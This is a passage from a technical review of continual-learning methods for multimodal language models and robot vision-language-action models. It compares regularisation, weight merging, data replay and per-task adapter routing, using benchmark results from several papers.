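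On the five domains of MLLM-CL, φ-DPO had a final score of 74.00 and a backward transfer of −0.37. Distillation in the same set-up scored 69.21 with a backward transfer of −2.71, and preference training without the extra factor scored 71.74 with −1.33. φ-DPO did not reduce learning on the new tasks, as its scores just after learning averaged 74.29, compared with 71.37 for distillation. On CoIN, φ-DPO had a final score of 68.86, six points above HiDe-LLaVA, the next best method in the comparison.

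The explanation for the low forgetting is less convincing. Unlike a distillation loss, which is lowest when the new and old models agree, this loss falls only as the new model moves away from the old one. Truong and colleagues prove two bounds for the version without the extra factor and conclude that a small preference loss keeps the models close. But under one of these bounds, the KL divergence between the models is at least $(\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}})^2$ divided by a constant. The loss starts at $\log 2$, so this minimum grows as the loss falls.

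A better explanation may be that the preference loss stops changing the model once $s$ is close to 1, which happens sooner with a larger $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, $s$ reaches 0.9 when $m$ is about 22, and at $\beta=0.5$, when $m$ is only 4.4. The wrong answers also give the model information about the new task that the competing methods did not have, which could account for much of the advantage in learning.

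### Merging the old and new weights

The simplest way to merge is to take a weighted average after training:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Mitchell Wortsman and others popularised interpolating between the old and tuned weights for CLIP in 2022, under the name WiSE-FT. A mixing coefficient $\alpha$ of 0 restores the old model, and an $\alpha$ of 1 keeps the tuned one. If the damage to old abilities grows with the square of the distance moved, stopping halfway leaves only a quarter of it. By the same reasoning, the new task's loss rises by only a quarter of the increase that undoing all the tuning would cause. This makes merging attractive, provided that both losses are close to quadratic between the two sets of weights.

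WiSE-FT performed poorly over the eleven CLIP tasks. Luo and colleagues report that it ended at 77.7, compared with 86.1 for KeepLoRA. Its accuracy on car models before it was trained on them averaged 26.8%, even lower than under Learning without Forgetting.

Model Tailor (2024) was an early merging method for large multimodal models. It keeps about 10% of the weight changes from tuning, resets the rest, and adjusts the changes it keeps to make up for the performance lost on the new task. A rival method, DARE, drops changes at random. When it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the rest by ten so that the average effect on each layer's output stays the same.

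*AdaDARE-γ* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines random dropping with a better choice of which changes to keep. It keeps each change with a probability proportional to the change's size times the square root of an estimated curvature. If it keeps 10% of changes on average, a change for which this product is three times the average has a 30% chance of being kept. The method then divides each kept change by its probability of being kept and multiplies all of them by a factor $\gamma$, which plays the role of $\alpha$.

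They tuned LLaVA-1.5 on Flickr30k captions and used $\gamma=0.5$. The middle column averages eight benchmarks.

| Method | Older benchmarks | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 66.0 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary tuning | 59.6 | 93.2 |
| DARE | 60.2 | 91.9 |
| Model Tailor | 64.2 | 91.9 |
| AdaDARE-γ | 65.6 | 90.1 |

The method recovered nearly all the loss and gave up 3.1 of the 81 points gained on captions. InstructBLIP gave up more on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, keeping only 71% of its gain. The main comparisons omit a plain average at $\alpha=0.5$, so they don't show how much of the retention comes from choosing the changes and how much from halving them. DARE, which does not shrink the changes on average, retained little more than ordinary tuning.

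Merging is less reliable when tuning reaches the early layers. Hwang and colleagues found that Model Tailor, DARE and a related method remained stable when only the last 4 to 16 layers were tuned, but collapsed when earlier layers were included. When the last 20 layers of NVILA-Lite-2B were tuned on ImageNet-R, Model Tailor scored 33.4 on older benchmarks and 80.3 on the new task, while Model-Dowser scored 58.8 and 90.3.

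### Merging in robots

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (December 2025) ran a more practical test in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*. They tuned models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. They used 50 demonstrations to teach a real arm to wipe a whiteboard and 100 to teach it to put plates in a rack. They then tested it in the training scene, in scenes with different objects, backgrounds or camera angles, and on 44 other tasks.

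Merging improved the new skill where conditions varied and also protected old skills. Ordinary tuning methods succeeded 70% to 80% of the time in the training scene but only 30% to 50% in the changed scenes, where the merged models reached nearly 80% on the whiteboard and more than 60% on the plates. The merged models also did as well as the original model on the 44 other tasks.

In simulation, Yadav and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At low values, the model almost never completed the new task. As $\alpha$ increased, success rose sharply and peaked at a value below 1. The squared-distance argument predicts a smooth trade-off, but this does not appear in success rates because a robot that has half learned a movement may still fail every time. Averaging only the language model's weights worked about as well as averaging all the weights.

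To see whether a better learning rate would make merging unnecessary, they tuned the model on one simulated task at four rates and tested it every 100 steps. The highest rate drove performance to nearly zero on all three kinds of test. Lower rates preserved more of the old skills and still taught the task in the training scene, but the model did worse in changed scenes and still gradually lost old skills. This is evidence that lowering the learning rate is not always enough, although it comes from a single task with about 45 demonstrations.

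Yadav and colleagues also taught the two real tasks one after the other, merging after each. The merged model beat one trained on a mixture of old and new data without merging. When each round starts from the last merged model, merging adds $\alpha$ times that round's change to the weights. Earlier skills therefore do not fade through averaging, but the changes accumulate, and two tasks are too few to show when those changes begin to conflict. The best version of the method also mixed original training data into the tuning.

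### Who sets the strength, and with what data?

All these methods have a setting that trades learning for retention. The table shows what happened as three teams increased the protection.

| Method and new task | Setting | New-task score | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ-DPO, five domains | $\beta=0.01$ | 75.4 | −2.66 (backward transfer) |
| | $\beta=0.1$ | 74.3 | −0.37 |
| | $\beta=0.5$ | 72.1 | −0.32 |
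| AWARe, IconQA | 1% frozen | 82.7 | 95.6% kept |
| | 30% frozen | 86.9 | 98.4% kept |
| | 90% frozen | 54.6 | 99.8% kept |
| Model-Dowser, ImageNet-R | 10% frozen | 92.6 | 24.9 (average score) |
| | 50% frozen | 92.2 | 47.5 |
| | 90% frozen | 90.5 | 56.6 |

In AWARe, raising the frozen share from 30% to 90% preserved another 1.4% of the old scores but lowered the new-task score by 32 points. Model-Dowser was still improving at 90% frozen, because it spreads the frozen weights over the whole language model, while AWARe trains only a few kinds of layer in the first place. No single setting is right for every method, and one that works on one model or task may work poorly on another.

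Choosing the setting therefore requires testing on questions about old abilities, even when training does not use them. Xie and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ by hand between 0.4 and 0.8, using validation data from the new task and from VQAv2. VQAv2 is also one of the older benchmarks in their results, so this slightly favours their method. Yadav and colleagues were more careful. For the real robot, they chose $\alpha$ from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on one changed scene and kept two other scenes for the final test. JoMe solves for the merged LoRA update instead of choosing an average, but it still multiplies the result by a hand-picked factor.

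With well-chosen settings, penalties and weight merging suit someone who tunes a downloaded model a few times and doesn't want it to be larger at test time. Most of these methods need little or no old data, although training may require a second copy of the model or stored statistics. They are least suitable when a new task requires large changes to the weights or directions that old tasks rely on, because any protection strong enough to preserve the old tasks also blocks learning the new one. This conflict is more likely in long sequences, and none of these experiments used more than eleven tasks.

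## How much does replaying old data help?

Replay mixes old examples into the training data for the new task. These can come from earlier tuning tasks, from general instruction data that stands in for unavailable pretraining data, or from text that the model generates itself. Unlike a penalty, replay doesn't require an estimate of which weight changes will harm old abilities.

### From a memory to a training batch

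*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear recipe for replaying earlier tasks. The model is a vision-language-action model, the kind of robot model that Yadav and colleagues tuned and merged. In one sequence, a single robot arm learned five tasks, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, from 500 human demonstrations per task.

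The memory has room for 100 demonstrations. After the first task, the program fills it with random demonstrations of that task. After the second, it replaces half of these with demonstrations of the second task. By the end, the memory holds 20 demonstrations of each of the five tasks. At each step of training on a new task, the program draws a batch from the memory with probability 0.2 and a batch of new demonstrations otherwise. It trains for 5,000 steps instead of 4,000, so the model still sees about 4,000 batches of the new task.

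Other systems put old and new examples in the same batch, often in equal numbers. The usual baseline for large multimodal models, which *SAME* (2026) calls Replay-LoRA, stores a subset of past instructions and trains one set of LoRA weights on old and new examples together.

If $f$ is the share of replayed batches and $\mathcal{M}$ is the memory, the average update follows the gradient

$$(1-f)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}})+f\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{M}).$$

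Sequential fine-tuning updates the model using only the gradient of the loss on new data. Replay adds the gradient on a sample of old examples, which counteracts changes that would harm old answers. This second term estimates the gradient of the loss on all the old data. With 100 random examples, the standard error of the estimate is a tenth of the standard deviation of the gradients from single examples.

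Replay trains repeatedly on the same stored examples instead of drawing a fresh sample of the old data each time. The weights adapt to those examples, so the loss on them can stay low while the loss on the rest of the old data rises.

### When the memory is too small

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expert Replay*, measured this overfitting in a simulated robot. The model first learned to put a bowl on a stove, then learned to put it on a cabinet while replaying 100 stored frames of the first task. Before learning the second task, it succeeded at the first in 43 and 39 of 50 trials in two training runs. Afterwards, when told to put the bowl on the stove, it put it on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 trials.

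They then compared the model's outputs before and after the second task, on eight stored frames and eight unstored frames from the same demonstrations. The outputs changed 21.9 times as much on the unstored frames as on the stored ones in one run, and 68.3 times as much in the other.

Doubling the number of replayed examples in each update did not solve the problem, because replay does not directly train the model to follow old instructions in scenes missing from the memory. If two models give the same outputs on all the training data and differ only in how they follow old instructions in those missing scenes, their training losses are equal however often each example is replayed. Minimising the loss therefore does not select for the model that still follows the instructions, although a model may still generalise correctly.

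Chen and colleagues therefore added distillation to replay, using images from the new task paired with old instructions. Across three sets of ten simulated tasks, distillation raised average final success from 52.7% to 71.5% for one model and from 72.5% to 92.6% for another. On the two sets with the clearest comparison, the first model also learned new tasks at least as well as with replay alone. Adding elastic weight consolidation to replay instead raised that model's final success to 65.9%, so a penalty can help when the memory is small.

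Whole demonstrations cover more situations than scattered frames. On a real robot arm, Zhu and colleagues measured a backward transfer of −81.0 without replay and +0.25 with replay of only ten complete demonstrations in total from all earlier tasks.

The share of training batches drawn from memory also matters. With the larger memory of 100 demonstrations, backward transfer was −21.1 at a 5% share, −8.75 at 10%, +1.5 at 20% and +8.7 at 50%. But at 50% the robot learned new tasks less well. That may explain part of the +8.7, since a poorly learned task has more room to improve through later replay.

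### Choosing examples as tasks accumulate

*Adapt-∞* (Maharana, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of which old examples are worth reusing when tuning large multimodal models. It assumes that all earlier datasets remain available and that training time is the limit. The researchers started with LLaVA-1.5-7B and its 665,000 instruction examples, then added five datasets of 3,000 to 2.1 million examples each, including Chinese captions, questions about several images and object detection.

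Before each round, Adapt-∞ pools the old and new data and selects 25,000 examples. It groups the examples by the gradient each would produce in a middle layer of the model, since examples with similar gradients tend to use similar skills. Each group receives an equal share of the training budget, as far as its size allows.

Within each group, the method chooses among four ways of scoring examples. It picks the one whose scores are most evenly spread and samples across most of the range, so that training includes both easy and hard examples. One of the four measures how much the image helps:

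$$\text{image grounding}=\frac{\text{perplexity of the text without the image}}{\text{perplexity of the text with the image}}.$$

If the perplexity is 12 without the image and 3 with it, the score is 4. A score near 1 means the image hardly helps the model predict the text. LITE-Adapt-∞, a version that needs less computation, also permanently deletes near-duplicates from the pool after each round.

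In the table, the forgetting rate is the average percentage fall in a skill from one round to the next, counting any rise as zero. The hours are for eight A100 GPUs.

| Data used in each round | Final average score | Forgetting rate | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset only | 32.0 | 26.0% | not given |
| New dataset and 10% of past datasets | 43.4 | 6.6% | not given |
| 25,000 random examples from the pool | 47.2 | 2.1% | 21 |
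| 25,000 examples chosen by Adapt-∞ | 50.5 | 0.9% | 116.5 |
| 25,000 examples chosen by LITE-Adapt-∞ | 49.6 | 1.3% | 56.4 |
| All datasets at once | 46.1 | not applicable | not given |

Random sampling from the pool prevented most of the forgetting. Adapt-∞ added 3.3 points to the final score but took more than five times as long, mainly because it computes a gradient for every example. Maharana and colleagues did not test whether using the extra time to train on more random examples would have worked as well.

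Random sampling also beat joint training on all the data. Both use the same mixture of tasks, so random sampling may have done better because it involved far fewer updates and therefore changed the original model less.

Most of the benefit of Adapt-∞ seems to come from balancing skills. Selecting examples by the size of the model's error, without grouping them, gave a final score of 43.9, worse than random selection. Using the same measure within groups gave 49.1.

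*Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a final score of 53.1 on UCIT without replay, 1.4 points above Adapt-∞. Both scores are well below the 61.24 that *MCITlib* reports for plain sequential LoRA, so this comparison is weak evidence against replay.

Replay may have a greater advantage in long task sequences. *SuRe* (2025) stores and replays the examples that a text-only model predicts worst. On a benchmark with many tasks, it reached a final accuracy of 77.3%, against 72.6% for OLieRA, a LoRA method that restricts the direction of updates. On a shorter benchmark, OLieRA scored higher, with 79.6% against 77.1%.

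### How much replay do pretrained robot models need?

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared two pretrained robot models, each with about three billion parameters, with three small models of 15 to 26 million parameters trained mostly from scratch. Each model learned sets of ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot learning. Training used equal numbers of old and new examples.

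The table gives averages over three sets of tasks. Forgetting is the average fall in success rate, in percentage points, from just after learning a task to each later stage. The column for the largest memory is recalculated to cover the same three sets as the other columns.

| Model | Success just after learning, 2% memory | Forgetting, 0.2% memory | Forgetting, 2% memory | Forgetting, 20% memory |
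|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, pretrained | 83.8 | 58.3 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| GR00T N1.5, pretrained | 94.1 | 74.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| BC-Diffusion Policy, small | 77.0 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 10.2 |
| BC-ViT, small | 60.9 | 59.7 | 49.2 | 18.9 |
| BC-Transformer, small | 67.5 | 71.0 | 46.3 | 26.2 |

The small models needed roughly ten times as much stored data to retain their skills about as well as the pretrained ones. But these averages don't support the paper's claim that pretrained models sometimes reach zero forgetting with a 2% memory. On a fourth, more varied set of tasks, Pi0 had 22.9 points of forgetting with a 2% memory, and GR00T had 52.5. With a 0.2% memory, pretraining did little to reduce forgetting.

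The study attributes most of the difference to pretraining. To test this, it compared three versions of Pi0: one with full pretraining, one pretrained only on images and text, and one trained from scratch. With a 20% memory, none forgot much, but the version trained from scratch learned less. Its success rate just after learning averaged 65.5%, compared with 86.3% for full pretraining and 89.9% for images and text only. With smaller memories, the pretrained versions also forgot less.

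Among versions of Pi0 trained from scratch, larger ones forgot less, so the comparison with the small models partly reflects a difference in size.

Pi0 also recovered much of its lost skill quickly. When retrained on a task it had partly forgotten, it returned to its earlier peak in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while BC-Transformer needed 33% to 187%. This suggests that pretrained models keep much of what a task requires even when they can no longer perform it, which makes a small amount of replay more effective.

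Replay did not noticeably reduce how well the pretrained models learned on the three main sets. On the more varied set, increasing the replay memory from 2% to 20% lowered the success rate measured just after learning, from 85.4% to 82.0% for GR00T and from 61.6% to 46.4% for the small diffusion model.

Zhu and colleagues criticise simulated benchmarks because their tasks closely resemble one another and may overlap with the models' pretraining data, but their results on real robots also support replay. Their replay recipe initially did less well when they alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, because one-arm training damaged two-arm skills. After they raised the share of replayed batches to 30% and sampled two-arm demonstrations twice as often, average backward transfer over the ten tasks was −2.7.

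Collecting more data for a robot's weak skills doesn't remove the need for replay. In *RECALL* (2026), training only on newly collected recovery data destroyed skills the robot already had. Mixing in all the old data kept success on those skills at 95.6%.

### When the original data is missing

Stored data from earlier tuning tasks does not cover everything the model learned before those tasks. Developers can sometimes replay data from that earlier training. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model tuned with some of its base model's post-training data, which the base model's developer had published. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a 10% share of pretraining data was enough to preserve a substantial amount of a language model's earlier knowledge.

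General data can also improve learning. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mixed general web text into the tuning of language models while keeping the total number of training steps fixed. With replay, the models used the new data 1.87 times as efficiently for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Replay, a common protection against forgetting, thus also improved plasticity in these cases. In large multimodal models, general instruction data also helps against the overfitting to one question type that Li and colleagues found on ImageNet.

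When the original data is secret, a language model can generate a substitute. *Forgetting in Language Models* tests this by freezing a copy of the model before tuning and sampling text from it. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of replay. The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence between the frozen and current models' predictions. If the frozen model $\pi$ generated the text $x$, the two are closely related:

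$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}\big[\log p_\pi(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first term does not depend on the weights being trained, and the second is the next-token loss. Both losses therefore push the weights in the same direction on average. The KL version is less noisy because it compares probabilities for every possible token instead of treating one sampled token as the correct answer.

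This difference mattered in the study's largest experiment, which taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To generate replay data, the researchers gave the model only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, including research articles and program code. With the KL loss, this text almost completely prevented forgetting on three knowledge benchmarks, and so did text from another model's public training data. With the next-token loss, the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a second new kind of text.

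Replay also let small English models train faster on Spanish. Mixing English text into each batch allowed a high learning rate without most of the forgetting it normally causes. Very low learning rates may therefore be unnecessary when suitable old data is available.

Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none left. A model with six million parameters, pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, learned Spanish without losing English. After pretraining on 17,000 tokens per parameter, the same model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Better replay data would not remove this trade-off, because it depends on the model's capacity.

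These results all come from language models. Most had no more than 46 million parameters, and most experiments added only one new task. Extending the method to large multimodal models is harder because a model that outputs only text cannot generate the images for its own replay data. Developers could supply unrelated images and have the model generate answers, but this data would protect only the abilities that those images and questions use. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) also warns that generated examples can drift in quality and contain invented facts.

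Replay can work well in practice despite these problems. *EVE* (2026) tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on Earth science, mixed in general data and averaged the weights from ten runs. In its tests, this combination gave a better compromise between learning and retention than LoRA or regularisation.

### Is replay joint training in instalments?

If the memory holds all past data and every example is equally likely to enter a batch, replay is joint training that starts from the previous model. With a smaller memory, it only approximates joint training. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* that replay works partly because of this resemblance, since seeing old and new data together helps a model find features it would not learn from either dataset alone.

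Hess and colleagues trained a small network to separate odd from even digits in clean images, then small from large digits in noisy images. They tested it on separating odd from even digits in noisy images. To rule out forgetting, they saved a copy of the network after each task and trained a classifier on the features of both copies. The classifier did better than sequential training but worse than joint training, even though the copies preserved everything the network had learned. They found a similar gap when they divided ordinary image datasets into four random parts.

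Distillation retained old features in these experiments but did not provide this extra benefit. The evidence comes from small vision models, and a large multimodal model may already have learned many of the shared features in pretraining.

Replay still takes much less compute than repeated joint training. If ten tasks are the same size, retraining the original model on all the data so far each time a task arrives takes 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55 times as much compute as training on one task. The robot recipe with 20% replay takes 12.25 times as much. But a memory of fixed size holds fewer examples of each earlier task as more tasks arrive. By the tenth task, a memory of 100 demonstrations has only about 11 for each earlier one.

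Storing images takes little space at this scale. The full set of 4,000 robot demonstrations takes 35 gigabytes, so 100 demonstrations take roughly one. Permission is often a greater obstacle, since a dataset's licence or privacy rules may restrict later use. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* reports replay methods separately from those that store no examples, because replay uses information the others do not have.

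Replay even beat joint training on the real robots when both used the same number of training steps. Zhu and colleagues report a final score of 97.2 for replay on both the one-arm and two-arm sequences, compared with 82.6 and 83.2 for joint training. They attribute the difference to conflicts between tasks trained at the same time, but did not test this explanation. Most of the one-arm gap came from a single task, pressing a button, on which joint training scored only 33.3. These results come from one training seed, and longer joint training might have narrowed the gap.

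## Can each task have its own parameters?

Replay still uses one set of weights for every task. Parameter isolation instead gives each task its own small set, usually a LoRA update, and freezes it so that later training cannot overwrite it. The difficulty is then choosing the right set at test time, when questions come without task labels.

### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose each task's adapter scores $a$ on its own questions and $b$ on questions from other tasks, and the router picks the right adapter with probability $p$. The expected score is

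$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

With $a=90$, $b=20$ and $p=0.8$, this comes to $72+4=76$. Routing errors lower the score by 14 points even though no adapter has gotten worse.

This loss appears as forgetting in the accuracy table. After the first task there is only one adapter, so the task scores 90. If the router later has to choose among ten adapters and picks the right one 80% of the time, the score falls to 76, even though the first adapter hasn't changed.

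The formula also shows when isolation is worthwhile. If a single shared set of weights would score 80, the router has to be right at least 86% of the time for isolation to match it. If wrong adapters scored 70 instead of 20, the router would only have to be right 50% of the time, because each error would lower the score less.

### One adapter per task

MR-LoRA, proposed in *MLLM-CL*, almost completely isolates each task's parameters. For each task, it trains a new LoRA update starting from the original model and stores 20 of the task's image-question pairs without their answers. It then trains one more LoRA update, the router, on all the pairs stored so far.

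At test time, the model first runs with the router update. The prompt describes each adapter's speciality and asks for the letter of the best one. The model then runs again with the chosen adapter and answers the question.

The table shows how routing accuracy and final scores changed with the number of stored pairs. The first two tasks come from the five-domain sequence and the third from the ability sequence.

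| Task | Stored pairs per task | Routed to its own adapter | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10 | 69.2% | 54.3 |
| Medicine | 50 | 98.6% | 63.3 |
| Science | 20 | 91.9% | 52.5 |
| Science | 100 | 98.7% | 54.4 |
| Reading text | 10 | 33.9% | 35.0 |
| Reading text | 20 | 50.0% | 35.0 |

The two medical rows fit the formula with $a\approx64$ and $b\approx33$, assuming misrouted questions are of average difficulty. Choosing the wrong adapter for a medical question therefore lowers the expected score by about 30 points. For reading text, the router was wrong at least half the time with no visible drop in score. *MLLM-CL* suggests that the adapters for mathematics and graphical interfaces can also read text, since their training images contain equations and web pages.

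The paper also argues that misrouting can help. MR-LoRA scored 52.48 on science, while a single LoRA update trained only on science scored 50.17. In one example, the medical adapter correctly answered a science question that the science adapter got wrong. But across the five router settings tested, the science score rose every time routing accuracy rose. The science adapter was therefore better on average for science questions, and MR-LoRA's two-point lead probably has another cause, such as a difference between training runs.

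Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2025), in *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*, remove both the stored examples and the second run. They train a LoRA update $B_iA_i$ for task $i$ and freeze it. Then they train a routing vector $v_i$ in each adapted layer for 100 steps on the same data, with the layer's output set to

$$h=W_0u+\sigma(v_i^\top u)\,B_iA_iu,$$

where $u$ is the layer's input and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector learns to turn the adapter up for inputs on which it helps. At test time, each layer computes $v_j^\top u$ for every task $j$ and applies the adapter with the highest value. It does this separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several adapters.

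On the five domains of MLLM-CL, an oracle that always uses the right adapter averages 69.8. Mohta and colleagues report 69.7 for their routing vectors and 69.6 for MR-LoRA, so routing errors lower the average by at most 0.2 points. Isolation therefore scores about three points higher than the 66.9 that Li and colleagues reached with a single set of weights and a low learning rate.

These domains are easy to tell apart, however, because a satellite photograph looks nothing like a tissue slide or a stock chart. Routing vectors may do worse on similar tasks. Each vector is trained only on its own task, so nothing in the training makes the vectors' values comparable.

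### Choosing prompts or top layers

*ModalPrompt* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the language model unchanged and learns ten vectors for each task, which it places in front of the image and question. Such vectors, called prompts, act like extra words that training can adjust freely.

A small projection layer condenses each task's prompts into one feature vector. To choose prompts, the system compares each vector with CLIP's features for the image and for the question, adds the two similarities and uses the three best-matching sets of prompts. During training on a new task, the old prompts stay frozen but can be added to the input, so training can build on them. An extra loss pulls the new task's feature vector towards the features of its own images and questions.

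Training on a new task does not overwrite the prompts for old tasks, but it may disrupt how the system matches prompts to questions. Zeng and colleagues describe a single projection layer that trains along with each new task's prompts. If that layer keeps changing, the feature vectors of old tasks change too, and the system may start choosing different prompts for old questions.

HiDe-LLaVA gives each task its own parameters only in the top layer. Guo and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 separately on each of the six UCIT tasks. They compared each layer's outputs across tasks and found them similar in most layers but clearly different in the last of the 32. They concluded that the lower layers learn general knowledge and the top layer learns what is specific to a task.

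HiDe-LLaVA therefore adds the tasks' LoRA updates together in the lower 31 layers and keeps them separate in the top layer. For each task, it stores the average CLIP features of the training images and instructions. A new input's similarity to task $j$, $r_j$, is the mean of its image and text similarities to these averages. Each task's top-layer adapter is weighted in proportion to $e^{r_j/0.1}$, so a task whose similarity is 0.2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. Using both image and text similarity worked better than using either alone, since some tasks share images but ask different questions, and others ask similar questions about different images.

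The table compares this design with merging or separating the adapters in every layer.

| LoRA updates on UCIT | Final average | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Merged in all layers | 61.26 | 38.3 million |
| Separate in the top layer only | 64.19 | 44.3 million |
| Separate in all layers | 67.62 | 229.6 million |

Separating the top layer gives nearly half the benefit of full separation with about 3% of the extra parameters. The rest of the benefit comes from separating the lower layers, so the adapters there are not interchangeable even though their layers produce similar outputs. HiDe-LLaVA can still forget, because the merged layers change with every new task and all tasks train the same projector.

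### Experts that every task shares

Several methods have many small parameter sets but do not reserve them for particular tasks. Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known one, MoELoRA, together with the CoIN benchmark, hoping that different sets would learn to follow different kinds of instruction. MoELoRA is a mixture of experts, in which each expert is a LoRA update and a gate weights their contributions:

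$$h=W_0x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,B_iA_i\,x,\qquad \omega=\operatorname{softmax}(W_Gx).$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $n$ is the number of experts and $W_G$ holds the gate's weights. Training on each new task still changes the gate and all the experts, so nothing protects what an expert learned earlier.

*Continual LLaVA* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a shared pool of low-rank updates instead of a gate. Each update has a learned key. A frozen text encoder turns the instruction into a vector, and the system averages the updates whose keys are most similar to it. It then adds a second, learned combination of the updates that earlier tasks selected, so that new tasks can reuse what related tasks learned.

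Cao and colleagues report average forgetting 13.25 points lower than with sequential tuning across domains that include charts, documents and medical questions. But training still updates whichever pool entries an instruction selects. If two tasks have similar instructions, training on the second can overwrite what the first stored. Instructions are also a weak guide to the task because six of the eight tasks in CoIN include an instruction to answer using a single word or phrase.

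*SAME* distinguishes two ways in which such mixtures forget. In router drift, the gate starts sending old inputs to different experts. In expert drift, new training changes the experts themselves.

To isolate router drift, the study kept the experts from the first CoIN task, ScienceQA, and swapped in gates from later stages. Accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points. The reverse test kept the experts from later stages and retrained only the gate on ScienceQA. Accuracy still declined as the sequence went on, so the experts had lost some of what the task needed. Expert drift seems to be the larger problem for this task, where MoELoRA lost 11.9 points in total.

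Much of the drop on ScienceQA came from output shift. After training on TextVQA, whose answers are mostly in lower case, 70.6% of the model's ScienceQA answers were correct except for being in lower case. Training on ImageNet, whose labels are capitalised, recovered part of the score. In another task order, MoELoRA ended at 0% on ScienceQA, again mostly because of format.

SAME reduces both kinds of drift by shrinking updates along directions in which past inputs were large. It multiplies the gradient for an expert by $(C+\mu I)^{-1}$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over past inputs and $\mu$ is a constant set to 0.9. If past inputs have an average squared size of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, the same gradient moves the expert about one-eleventh as far along the first direction as along the second. SAME limits changes to the gate in a similar but milder way. During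 each task, it also freezes experts that were important for earlier tasks but are rarely used for the new one.

On CoIN, average forgetting was 20.4 points for MoELoRA (recalculated from the losses on each task), 6.4 for HiDe-LLaVA and 4.2 for SAME. Stabilising the gate alone raised MoELoRA's final average from 50.6 to 61.3, and adding the other two measures raised it to 66.8. The 10.7-point gain from stabilising the gate seems to conflict with the small loss from router drift on ScienceQA. One explanation is that the gate's weights also scale the gradients that reach each expert. A steadier gate may therefore keep new tasks from changing experts that old tasks depend on.

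### Frozen experts whose combined output changes

CRAM freezes its experts after each task, yet one version of it lost 6.73 points through forgetting. The reason is that CRAM blends experts.

Tang and colleagues first sort instructions into groups by their CLIP text features, because tasks that require different answer formats interfere with one another. Within a group, each expert has a centroid, a point among the image features that marks the kind of image it handles. For an image with features $\xi$, the expert with centroid $w_k$ gets the weight

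$$\omega_k=\frac{\rho_k}{\sum_j\rho_j},\qquad \rho_k=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\xi-w_k\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $s$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance and the sum covers the experts in that group.

Suppose $\rho=0.9$ for an old image and the only expert in its group, so that expert has a weight of 1. If a new task adds an expert with $\rho=0.3$ for the same image, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The answer can change even though the old expert and its centroid haven't. The old expert also never trained alongside the new one, so their outputs may combine badly.

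CRAM addresses this by penalizing the new expert's response to input directions that old experts already use. O-LoRA uses the same idea, but here it limits how much a new expert disturbs the blend. On UCIT, the penalty cut average forgetting from 6.73 points to 1.35 and lowered average accuracy just after learning only from 76.42 to 75.67, a better trade-off than most methods achieve.

Grouping by instruction matters most when tasks can't be told apart by their images. Tang and colleagues built three tasks from the same kind of rendered scenes: adding two counts, giving one count, and answering a yes/no question about which count is larger. The final scores were 9.0, 20.0 and 86.6 with all three tasks in one group, and 76.2, 75.0 and 90.2 when CRAM put the yes/no task in a separate group.

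The results also depend heavily on the routing formula. When Tang and colleagues replaced the distance-based weights with cosine similarity, the final UCIT average fell from 74.73 to 55.29. The comparison with rival methods is less certain, because CRAM's paper reports 73.07 for SAME on UCIT, while SAME's own paper reports 67.12. On TriGap, a ten-task benchmark, CRAM leads the next best method by only about one point, 49.95 to 48.98, after a scoring error in the chemistry questions was corrected.

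The table sets out how far each method isolates its tasks.

| Method | Frozen after each task | What can still change for old tasks | Basis for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-LoRA | LoRA update | The router | Image and question, read by the tuned model |
| Routing vectors | LoRA update and vectors | Which adapter has the highest value | Each layer's input, token by token |
| ModalPrompt | Ten prompt vectors | Possibly the matching | CLIP features of image and question |
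| HiDe-LLaVA | Top-layer LoRA update | Merged lower layers and projector | CLIP features of image and question |
| CRAM | Experts and centroids | The blend within a group | Instruction, then image |
| Continual LLaVA | No pool entries | Updates and keys in the pool | Instruction |
| MoELoRA, SAME | No experts permanently | Experts and gate | Each layer's input |

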